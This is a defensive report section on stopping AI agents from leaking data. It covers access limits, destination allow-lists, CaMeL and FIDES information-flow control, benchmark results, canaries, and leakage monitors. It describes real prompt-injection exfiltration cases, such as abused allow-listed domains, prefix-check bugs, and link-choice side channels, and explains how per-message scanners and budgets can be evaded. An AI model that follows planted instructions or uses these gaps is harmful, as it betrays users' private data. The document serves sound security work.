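A restriction can still protect data after an attacker has deceived the model if ordinary software outside the model enforces it. Such software can limit what the agent reads, which addresses it contacts and who may receive each piece of data. On a standard benchmark, the strictest designs stopped all or nearly all attacks, but their agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Data can still leak through approved destinations, careless human approval and the agent's choice of actions.

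### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. If the company assistant can't open personnel files while it answers a customer, nothing in the customer's email can make it leak one. As with the calendar tool described earlier, someone has to work out in advance what each task needs.

Access can also expire. A key that works for an hour is useless to a thief who finds it a week later, but expiry does not protect files copied while the key still worked. Short-lived access can interrupt long tasks, because the agent has to obtain a new key.

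Passwords and access keys don't need to be in the model's context. The model can write a call to the email tool, and the tool's software can add the password when it contacts the mail server. A planted instruction then cannot make the model reveal the password. But the attacker can still try to make the agent use the tool, so this does not protect the contents of the mailbox.

Keeping credentials away from the model works only if every tool enforces the restriction. In Google's Antigravity, a coding agent, the file-reading tools blocked access to a file of credentials, but the model could read it with a more general command tool. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, recommends giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft does little damage. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a stronger barrier, a program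 called nono, which uses the operating system's kernel to block sensitive folders and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The model can't override it.

### Limiting where data can go

A destination allow-list, which blocks requests to any unlisted address, stopped every leak in the tests described earlier. But the attackers in those tests had no way to receive data at an allowed address, and real lists often include services that an attacker can also use. Corgea's *Claude Code* reports the Hugging Face case in this table, and Willison reports the others.

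| Product | Allowed destination | Why it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent could upload files to an attacker's account on the same service |
| Superhuman, an email program | A Google Docs domain | The domain also hosts forms that store whatever a request contains |
| Google Antigravity | A site for logging web requests | Anyone can create a log there and read it |
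| Claude Code | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Requests raised download counts, which could encode data |

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, an approved service forwarded the data elsewhere. These cases are simpler because the attacker could read the data at the approved service itself. Allowing only specific accounts or pages would be safer than allowing whole domains, but the list takes more work to maintain.

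The software that checks the list can also have bugs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6186 · Anthropic · Claude-Code* (2026) describes a version of Claude Code that checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer name with the same beginning, and the software would treat it as trusted.

An agent that has to browse the open web can't use a short allow-list, but its software can restrict how it obtains addresses. Claude's web-fetch tool was designed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. The model couldn't open an address it had composed itself, so it couldn't leak a stolen password by writing it into one.

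In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported a vulnerability that Ayush Paul had found in this design. The tool could also open links in pages it had already fetched, so a malicious site could offer many links and work out private data from the series of links the agent chose. Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from past conversations. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by preventing the tool from following links inside fetched pages, which also removed a normal way of browsing.

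Developers who build on Claude can leave a similar gap. When the tool was released to them in 2025, it accepted any address in a user message, and many applications paste outsiders' text into those messages. Anthropic recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

For agents that write and run programs, the equivalent restriction is a sandbox with no network access. A program inside can process a salary table but can't send it anywhere, unless the sandbox has a flaw, as Copilot's did in ReLeak. The program also can't fetch anything it needs from the network. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, can run its tools in separate containers, which restrict access to files and other programs. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation, which Sophos quotes, warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary".

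### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, a setting that ChatGPT users can turn on, combines several of these restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker's server therefore can't receive data through the address of a page that ChatGPT opens. The announcement also mentions that ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards include protections against data theft through web addresses, but it doesn't explain them.

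OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what else users give up. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies, it can't download files for analysis, and code in its Canvas editor can't use the network. Deep research and agent mode don't work. Memory and uploaded files still work, so ChatGPT can read private data.

Lockdown Mode leaves some channels open. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, so an administrator has to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. The mode also doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings for allowed domains and request types. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all data theft.

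Willison (2026), who distrusts products that try to detect attacks, welcomed this design. It probably suits a lawyer who wants help with confidential documents, but it would be a poor fit for the company assistant because that assistant has to fetch current web pages and send email.

### Human approval and the Rule of Two

Human approval lets an agent keep a risky tool, but it protects data only if people read what they approve. In the Anthropic test described earlier, developers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them automatically. The Anthropic figure shows that approval alone is a weak defence, but not how much of the problem is fatigue.

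Exceptions to approval can also leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. No outsider received these emails, but images in them could send data to outside servers when the user opened the message. Willison notes that this data could include OneDrive download links that work without a login, which would give the attacker whole files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a rule for when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties:

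- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

This is close to the lethal trifecta, but C also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a file. An email assistant could satisfy the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending new messages only to trusted recipients. If it needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

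An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches a question on the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. A planted instruction from the internet may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

The main criticism is that the rule can make an agent seem safer than it is. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the accompanying diagram, which labels every pair of properties "Safe". Yet an agent with only B and C can still email a salary to the wrong colleague. Meta does warn in the text that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The limit to one session is another weakness if the agent has persistent memory, because an instruction planted there could take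 effect in a later session.

The rule also restricts harmless messages. Once the company assistant has opened one email from a stranger and one personnel file, every message it sends needs approval, even a lunch invitation.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A finer method has one model plan the task and another read untrusted text. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended it in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

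1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program gets the latest email, asks the reader for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the planner.
3. The reader, a model with no tools, receives the email. It has to return an email address and nothing else.
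4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address isn't a known, trusted one, it asks the user.

The first three steps are the Dual LLM pattern. An instruction planted in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the email. But it can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the message to the attacker. This would do little harm if the message were a reminder, but a lot if it contained a confidential document. CaMeL adds the last two steps to prevent this.

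The split also keeps the user's emails from the company that runs the planner, and the reader can be a smaller model on the user's own computer.

This protection requires somebody to write the policies and keep them up to date, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of approving exceptions. The planner also has to plan every step before it has seen any data, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", because the steps depend on what the list contains.

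### Secrecy and trust labels

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses information-flow control. It attaches a label to each piece of data, recording whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read the result:

$$\text{readers}(x\text{ and }y)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

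Ordinary software applies two checks before a tool call. The trust check allows an action with real consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The secrecy check allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose Priya asks the company assistant to compare Tom's salary with the figures on a web page and email the result to Dana in the personnel department. Only Priya and Dana may read Tom's personnel file. The web page is public, and anyone could have written it.

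At the start, the context is trusted and public. When the assistant opens the personnel file, the context stays trusted, but only Priya and Dana may now read it. The assistant then fetches the page. The software copies the address directly from Priya's request, so the address can't contain anything from the file. If the model had composed the address after reading the file, the secrecy check would have blocked the fetch. Once the page's text enters the context, it is secret and untrusted.

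| Email the assistant tries to send | Trust check | Secrecy check |
|---|---|---|
| To Dana, before it fetches the page | Passes | Passes |
| To an outside recruiter, before it fetches the page | Passes | Blocks |
| To a stranger, after it fetches the page | Blocks | Blocks |
| To Dana, after it fetches the page | Blocks | Passes |

The software blocks the last email, the one Priya asked for, because it can't detect whether the assistant is following her request or an instruction on the page.

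FIDES can often avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. It stores the page as a variable, and the planner receives only the variable's name. A separate model without tools compares the salary with the page and puts its answer in another variable. The planner then sends that answer to Dana without reading it. The policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body, so both checks pass. The page could still make the comparison wrong, but it couldn't redirect the email.

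Sometimes the planner needs information about untrusted data to choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict the reader's answer to a type such as yes or no. An attacker might control the answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

The secrecy check also works when there is no attacker. Suppose only Tom and the personnel department may read his message about surgery. The software would stop the assistant from mentioning the surgery to a client, but it would also block the harmless statement that Tom is unavailable, because that came from the same message. A label applies to the whole message, including the parts that aren't sensitive, unless someone labels the parts separately.

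Labels have to be correct, and the checks have to cover every outbound channel. By default, FIDES doesn't check the agent's replies to its user. Skipping that check would be a mistake in a product that loads images from those replies, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests that pair tasks with planted instructions. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the agent works in simulated versions of an office suite, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Software then checks for changes, such as a sent email or a money transfer.

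Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what percentage of ordinary tasks were completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

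The zeros exclude a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successes but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or already blocked. Across all tasks, completion fell from about 82% with the ordinary agent to about 52% with FIDES. Hiding untrusted text in variables helped everywhere except in travel, where the model often used the variables badly. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so the drop in completion should get smaller as models improve.

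The test favoured FIDES in one respect. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack in advance. A real company has to guess which data an attacker could write.

CaMeL's security results are about as good, but it completes fewer tasks. In a test by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite planted instructions based on which earlier attempts had succeeded or failed, and tested CaMeL and other defences against the rewritten instructions. This table combines *AutoDojo*'s results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash in the banking, travel and Slack environments.

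| Defence | Tasks completed | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| Progent, which derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| ROPE, which traces sensitive values back to the user | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT, which combines a plan with a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.5% |

No more than about 2% of the attacks on CaMeL succeeded with any of the five models tested. Rewording an attack does little against CaMeL, because it doesn't try to recognise attacks. Several of the researchers who ran the tests also developed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

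*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, calls the reduction in completed tasks "comparatively modest". That is hard to reconcile with the results of these two tests, though both used adapted versions of the software, and the second used mostly small, cheap models. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. CaMeL also took significantly longer than simple filters in *ToolFence* (2026).

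Newer systems try to reduce the drawbacks of these restrictions. SecureClaw lets the agent choose one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, and in its developers' test it completed 59 of the 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's whole program before it runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient, the software returns that path to the planner so it can write a new program. This prevents the agent from doing half a task before reaching a forbidden step. *CapLite* (2026) is a defence for small models that doesn't require the model to write its own security rules.

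### Leaks through the choice of action

An action can reveal a secret even if it contains no secret text. Suppose an agent opens one public web page if Tom earns more than £50,000 and another if he doesn't. Neither address mentions his salary, but anyone who can see which page the agent opened learns something about it. A series of *k* choices, each among *n* actions, can reveal up to *k* log₂ *n* bits, so thirty yes-or-no choices are enough to reveal a random nine-digit number.

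The leaks through Claude's web-fetch tool and Hugging Face's download counts were both of this kind. FIDES doesn't prevent them. Costa and colleagues decided that a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

CaMeL has related weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists gaps a company would have to close, including side channels (indirect signals such as how long a task takes), misplaced trust in the user's initial request, and manipulated output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger property, noninterference, for a mathematical model of such agents. The proof applies to a real product only as far as the product matches that mathematical model.

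An attacker may also influence which part of a legitimate plan the agent carries out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner had to write branches for situations such as a cookie notice covering the page. A fake notice in an advertisement could make the agent follow that branch and click through to the attacker's site. The attacker couldn't add a new action to the plan, but the extra checks the paper tested didn't reliably stop this attack.

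### Do useful agents need open access?

The main objection to all these restrictions is that people want agents precisely because they can combine private data, outside text and open communication. The drop from 82% to 52% with FIDES shows that this objection is serious.

Many tasks don't require the agent to read data before it decides what to do. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks required this, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. A fixed plan could in principle handle the rest, so many of the failures on those tasks come from the model's mistakes and could become rarer.

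Open-ended tasks are harder to protect, and how many of them an agent can still complete depends heavily on the defence's design. Ma and colleagues also ran some of the defences on a benchmark of coding, shopping and everyday tasks. With GPT-4o mini, Progent cut task completion from 46.7% to 6.7%, which would make most agents useless. ROPE cut it only to 43.3% and let through 2.9% of the adaptive attacks, compared with 59.1% with no defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ROPE reduced completion more, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

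Restrictions make an agent less useful, but the tasks they block are often the most dangerous ones, such as carrying out whatever a web page says. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o mini agent when users left the choice of action entirely to outside text, compared with 43.3% when users specified the action and all its details.

Agents that operate a whole computer currently lose the most performance under these restrictions. Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when the agent gets five attempts at each task and the best one counts. On the first attempt, the agent completed only 28% of the tasks that the same model had completed without the restrictions.

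The company assistant could often keep both its access to private data and its ability to email people outside the company. When it answers a customer's question about an order, for example, the software can take the reply address from the customer's record instead of the incoming email. The customer is allowed to read that record, so the secrecy check passes. A planted instruction might still spoil the wording of the reply, but it couldn't make the email tool send the record to anyone else.

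## How should controls be chosen and tested for a particular agent?

A company should remove whatever data, inputs and outbound channels the agent's tasks don't need, restrict the rest, and use scanners and logs for what still gets through. It should then test the whole system with fake secrets over several hundred varied trials, because a short test without leaks is only weak evidence that the system is safe. The 2026 edition of OWASP's risk list, which Rahman and Kim quote, advises building the system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model.

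### Which protection works on which leak

| Leak | Scanners | Training methods that limit memorisation | Restrictions on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text from the weights | Reduce it, by catching fixed formats in the training records or in replies | Reduce it, most reliably when the company combines deduplication with differential privacy | Do not touch what the model writes to its user, but can stop tools from sending it elsewhere |
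| Data the agent overshares by mistake | Reduce it, but miss facts that are sensitive only because of who receives them | Do not touch it | Prevent it for data the agent can't read, and reduce it for the rest by checking recipients |
| Data an outsider steals with planted instructions | Reduce it, but miss disguised data | Do not touch it | Prevent it through the channels they close, but not through approved destinations |

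A company can mostly ignore the training column if it never fine-tunes on private data. If it does, restrictions can't compensate, because the person questioning the model gets the answer directly. The only sure way to keep a support ticket out of the weights is not to train on it.

### Applying this to the company assistant

The company first needs an inventory of the assistant's sensitive data, the untrusted text that reaches it, and the ways it can send data out. The sensitive data are the customers' words in its weights, the personnel files, staff mail and the passwords its tools use. Untrusted text comes from outside mail, attachments and web pages. The assistant can send data out by email, in web requests, through images and links in its replies, and in any file it saves where outsiders or other software can open it. The inventory should cover everything the assistant can do, including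 features nobody uses.

Few tasks need everything on that list. Answering a customer takes the order record and the product manual, so the company can split the assistant in two. One assistant answers customers and can't open personnel files. The other works for the personnel department and can't browse the web, read outside mail or write to anyone outside the company. This is less convenient for staff, since Priya would have to copy the figures across herself to compare Tom's salary with a web page. According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, OWASP calls this principle "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

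The company should also stop using the model fine-tuned on raw tickets. It can fine-tune again on deduplicated and rewritten tickets, or use the original model with a searchable manual. Either option loses some of what the model learned from the raw tickets, though the rewritten tickets should keep the house style.

Government guidance is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the personnel assistant shouldn't be deployed at all. This seems too strict for an assistant that reads nothing from outsiders and can't send anything out, although it could still reveal too much to colleagues. But the guidance is a reasonable default, and a company that departs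 from it should be able to explain why.

The customer assistant still has to read strangers' mail and reply to it, so ordinary software should limit where the replies go. The software can take each reply address from the customer's record, refuse web addresses that the model composed, and block images from outside servers. With these limits, a customer who writes from a new address has to wait for a staff member, and the assistant can't follow every link it finds.

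The joint guidance also lists outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need human approval because mistakes can do serious harm. Asking staff to approve every web request would be unwise, because developers in Anthropic's test rarely refused dangerous commands. The company would do better to require approval only in unusual cases, such as the first email to an unknown address, and accept the delay.

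Scanners come next, and should check replies and the arguments of every tool that can send data for card numbers, known key formats and matches with payroll records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends tuning data loss prevention to the behaviour of agents, which presumably includes watching web requests as closely as email. Staff will have to spend time on false alarms, and the scanners will occasionally block harmless messages.

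Finally, the company needs a log of which tools the agent used, what information it retrieved and what it sent. According to the guidance, agents should run where they can't write to their own logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log. Full logs take up storage and create a second copy of the sensitive data, so the company has to restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

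The guidance recommends introducing agents in phases. The customer assistant could begin by drafting replies for staff to send, which saves less time but lets the company find mistakes before customers see them.

### Testing with canaries

A canary lets the company test for leaks without risking a real secret. It has to resemble the data it stands in for and be unique, so that finding it elsewhere can only mean a leak.

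To test what the model memorises, the company adds invented customers to the tickets before fine-tuning. Some of their details should occur once and others ten or fifty times, to match the repetition in real threads. After fine-tuning, testers try to make the model output those details, using both the text that preceded them and unrelated prompts, because a model that doesn't leak them in the original context may still leak them elsewhere. The invented phone numbers shouldn't belong to real people, since nobody can remove them from the weights afterwards.

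To test whether an agent leaks data it is using, a tester can put a canary, such as a fake salary or access key, among the real material for a task. The tester then runs the task and searches everything the agent sends for the canary. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes a version for models that an outside provider runs. The company embeds unique markers in the data it sends to the provider and watches for them elsewhere.

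Canaries in files can stay in place after testing to serve as alarms. The company might add an invented employee to the payroll, or leave a fake access key in a configuration file and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. Even if the agent disguises the key when leaking it, the thief has to restore the original key before trying it, which triggers the alert. A fake salary gives no such warning because it isn't used to log in to anything.

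The kind of canary affects the result. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), which planted meaningless strings in models' instructions, recommends repeating its test with personal data, credentials and financial data, in case models leak these at different rates. They probably do, since the agents tested by Guo and colleagues leaked credit card details far less often than booking details. A company that tested only with fake card numbers would therefore underestimate how much its agent leaks.

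### How often would a canary catch a thief?

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose the agent's context contains *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and a thief takes one of them at random. If the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β, then

$$\Pr(\text{caught})=\frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta)$$

With two real credentials, eight fake ones and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detecting a thief who tries one at random is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Ten more fakes would raise it to about 86%, but adding more could never raise it above 95%. Moving the two real credentials out of the context would raise it to 95% without more fakes and leave no real credentials there to steal.

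The formula fails if the thief can tell the real credentials from the fakes. A label such as "live database" could identify a real credential, and a wrong length or invalid checksum would expose a fake. The chance of catching the thief could then fall close to zero. Chauhan and Revankar therefore generate their canaries from a statistical model of the characters in real credentials. A thief who takes more credentials is easier to catch, since one who takes two of the ten at random has only a one in 45 chance of avoiding every fake.

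Disguising the stolen text raises β, and some attacks never touch a canary. On a mixture of public attack collections, the canary detector alone caught only 30% of attacks, though it raised no false alarms. An alert is therefore strong evidence of a leak, but an agent that triggers no alerts may well be leaking data.

The prototype also checks only the agent's replies and not the arguments of its tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. When Lan and colleagues tested data theft through web requests, the replies nearly always looked harmless, so a company should also search the arguments for canaries before the tools run.

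### How many clean trials are enough?

Rahman and Kim ran 48 trials of ChatGPT without a leak, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7%, so showing a lower rate takes more trials. An agent that leaks in 1% of trials has a 0.99ⁿ probability of completing *n* independent trials without a leak. This probability falls below 0.05 at 299 trials, so the company needs 299 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Rahman and Kim's slightly stricter method would require about 380. If one trial leaks, the simpler calculation requires about 470 trials in total. A company that fixes the cause of a leak should restart the count, because it is now testing a different system.

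Even a leak rate of 1% may be too high. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For oversharing, every ordinary message counts as an attempt. At the 2,000 messages a day assumed earlier, a 1% rate would mean about 20 leaks a day.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, though. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by a US government centre in January 2025, reports a test in which five malicious tasks were each tried 25 times on an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Independent attempts with equal chances of success would have raised it to almost 100%. As with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, some targets were much harder than others.

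Running one attack 300 times measures little besides the agent's resistance to that attack, so a company should spread its 300 trials across many tasks, wordings and outbound channels, with a few repeats of each.

Tests should also include attacks developed against the specific agent. In the same work, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, built for that model by US and UK government testers, succeeded 81% of the time. The model is two years old and current ones resist far better, but the gap shows that a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. CAISI also recommends reporting each malicious task separately, because an average gives equal weight to an innocuous email and the theft of a user's largest files.

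A test result applies only to the version tested. A new model, tool, product feature or developer instruction can change the result, so the company should keep its tests in a form it can rerun automatically.

### Leaks spread over many messages

A scanner that checks messages one at a time can miss a secret that leaks in pieces. If an agent reveals one character of a 12-character password in each reply, no reply contains anything that looks like a password, but the attacker has all of it after twelve replies.

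Chauhan and Revankar built a monitor that adds up the leakage over a conversation. After each reply, a small model compares the reply with the real secret data and with 16 decoys, and estimates the probability *q* that the real data goes with that reply. The reply's score, in bits, is

$$\log_2(17q)$$

A reply that reveals nothing leaves the real data no more likely than any decoy, so *q* is 1/17 and the score is zero. If the reply clearly matches the real data, *q* is close to 1 and the score is about 4.1 bits. The monitor blocks the reply that brings the running total of scores to a set budget, which was 10 bits in the main test.

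That test used 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns leaked a small part of a secret. The monitor caught 90% of them. Llama Guard, a model that classified each message separately, caught 12%, a canary check caught 6%, and a search for the exact secret caught none.

The idea is sound, but the test is weak evidence of how well it would work in practice. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the 50 test conversations themselves, and with so few, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, even for conversations like these. The score is also an estimate and can understate how much has leaked. One random letter or digit carries almost 6 bits, which is more than the highest possible score for a whole reply.

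Because of that ceiling, the monitor's total can't reach a budget of 10 bits before the third reply, so the agent also needs an ordinary scanner to catch a secret that leaks all at once. In the test, the monitor typically stepped in around the ninth turn, and the attacks it missed were mostly short ones that ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company keeps a running total for each user or each secret.

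The same paper tests whether an attempted theft can be detected before the model writes anything. It uses an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. The probe reads them at the end of the prompt and measures how far they differ from the numbers for harmless prompts. Because it doesn't examine the output, encoding the secret doesn't hide the theft.

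On the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. In the broader test where canaries alone caught 30% of attacks, the probe caught 88%, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. The full system, which combined the probe with the other checks, caught 94%, compared with 71% without the probe.

Chauhan and Revankar warn against expecting such results outside the laboratory, where they knew in advance exactly where each credential was. They tested the probe on encodings absent from its training data, but not on attacks designed to fool it. At 2,000 prompts a day, a 1.5% false-alarm rate would mean about 30 false alarms a day. The probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies renting a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have, so the company assistant could use one only if it ran on an open model.

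### After a leak

Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies write and rehearse a response plan before an agent is compromised. In a separate notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed a way to interrupt or halt the agent among the controls a company may need. For the company assistant, the plan could be:

1. Stop the agent and preserve its logs, memory and recent files.
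2. Revoke the agent's own credentials and any others that entered its context, without waiting for proof that someone took them.
3. Use the logs to list everything the agent read and every address it contacted, and ask the provider for its records.
4. Find the planted text, if there was any, and remove it from mailboxes, shared files and the agent's memory.
5. Tell the people whose data leaked, and add the case to the tests before restarting the agent.

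A company can revoke an agent's access quickly only if it has prepared to do so. If ten tools share one permanent password, changing it stops all ten, so staff may hesitate to change it. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. The company can then cut off one agent without disturbing the rest, and a stolen credential may already have expired.

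Tracing a leak is harder, because searching the logs for a leaked salary will miss one that was disguised. It is safest to assume that everything in the agent's context leaked when it contacted an unknown address. The search also has to cover activity after the conversation ended, because in one of the ReLeak attacks the data left minutes later.

A company can replace a leaked password, but if a diagnosis or home address leaks, it can only limit further spread and warn the people affected.

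Data in the model's weights is even harder to take back. The company can't delete one customer's address from the weights, and methods for making a model forget were unreliable in tests by Che and colleagues. In the meantime, an output filter can block the exact address.

The dependable remedy is to withdraw the fine-tuned model, return to the version before fine-tuning and train again without the record. This is practical for the company assistant if the company has kept the original model and a list of which tickets went into each version. If the address came from the original model's training data, retraining would cost far more, and only that model's developer could do it. Even after retraining, anyone who has already downloaded the old model can still extract the tickets from it.
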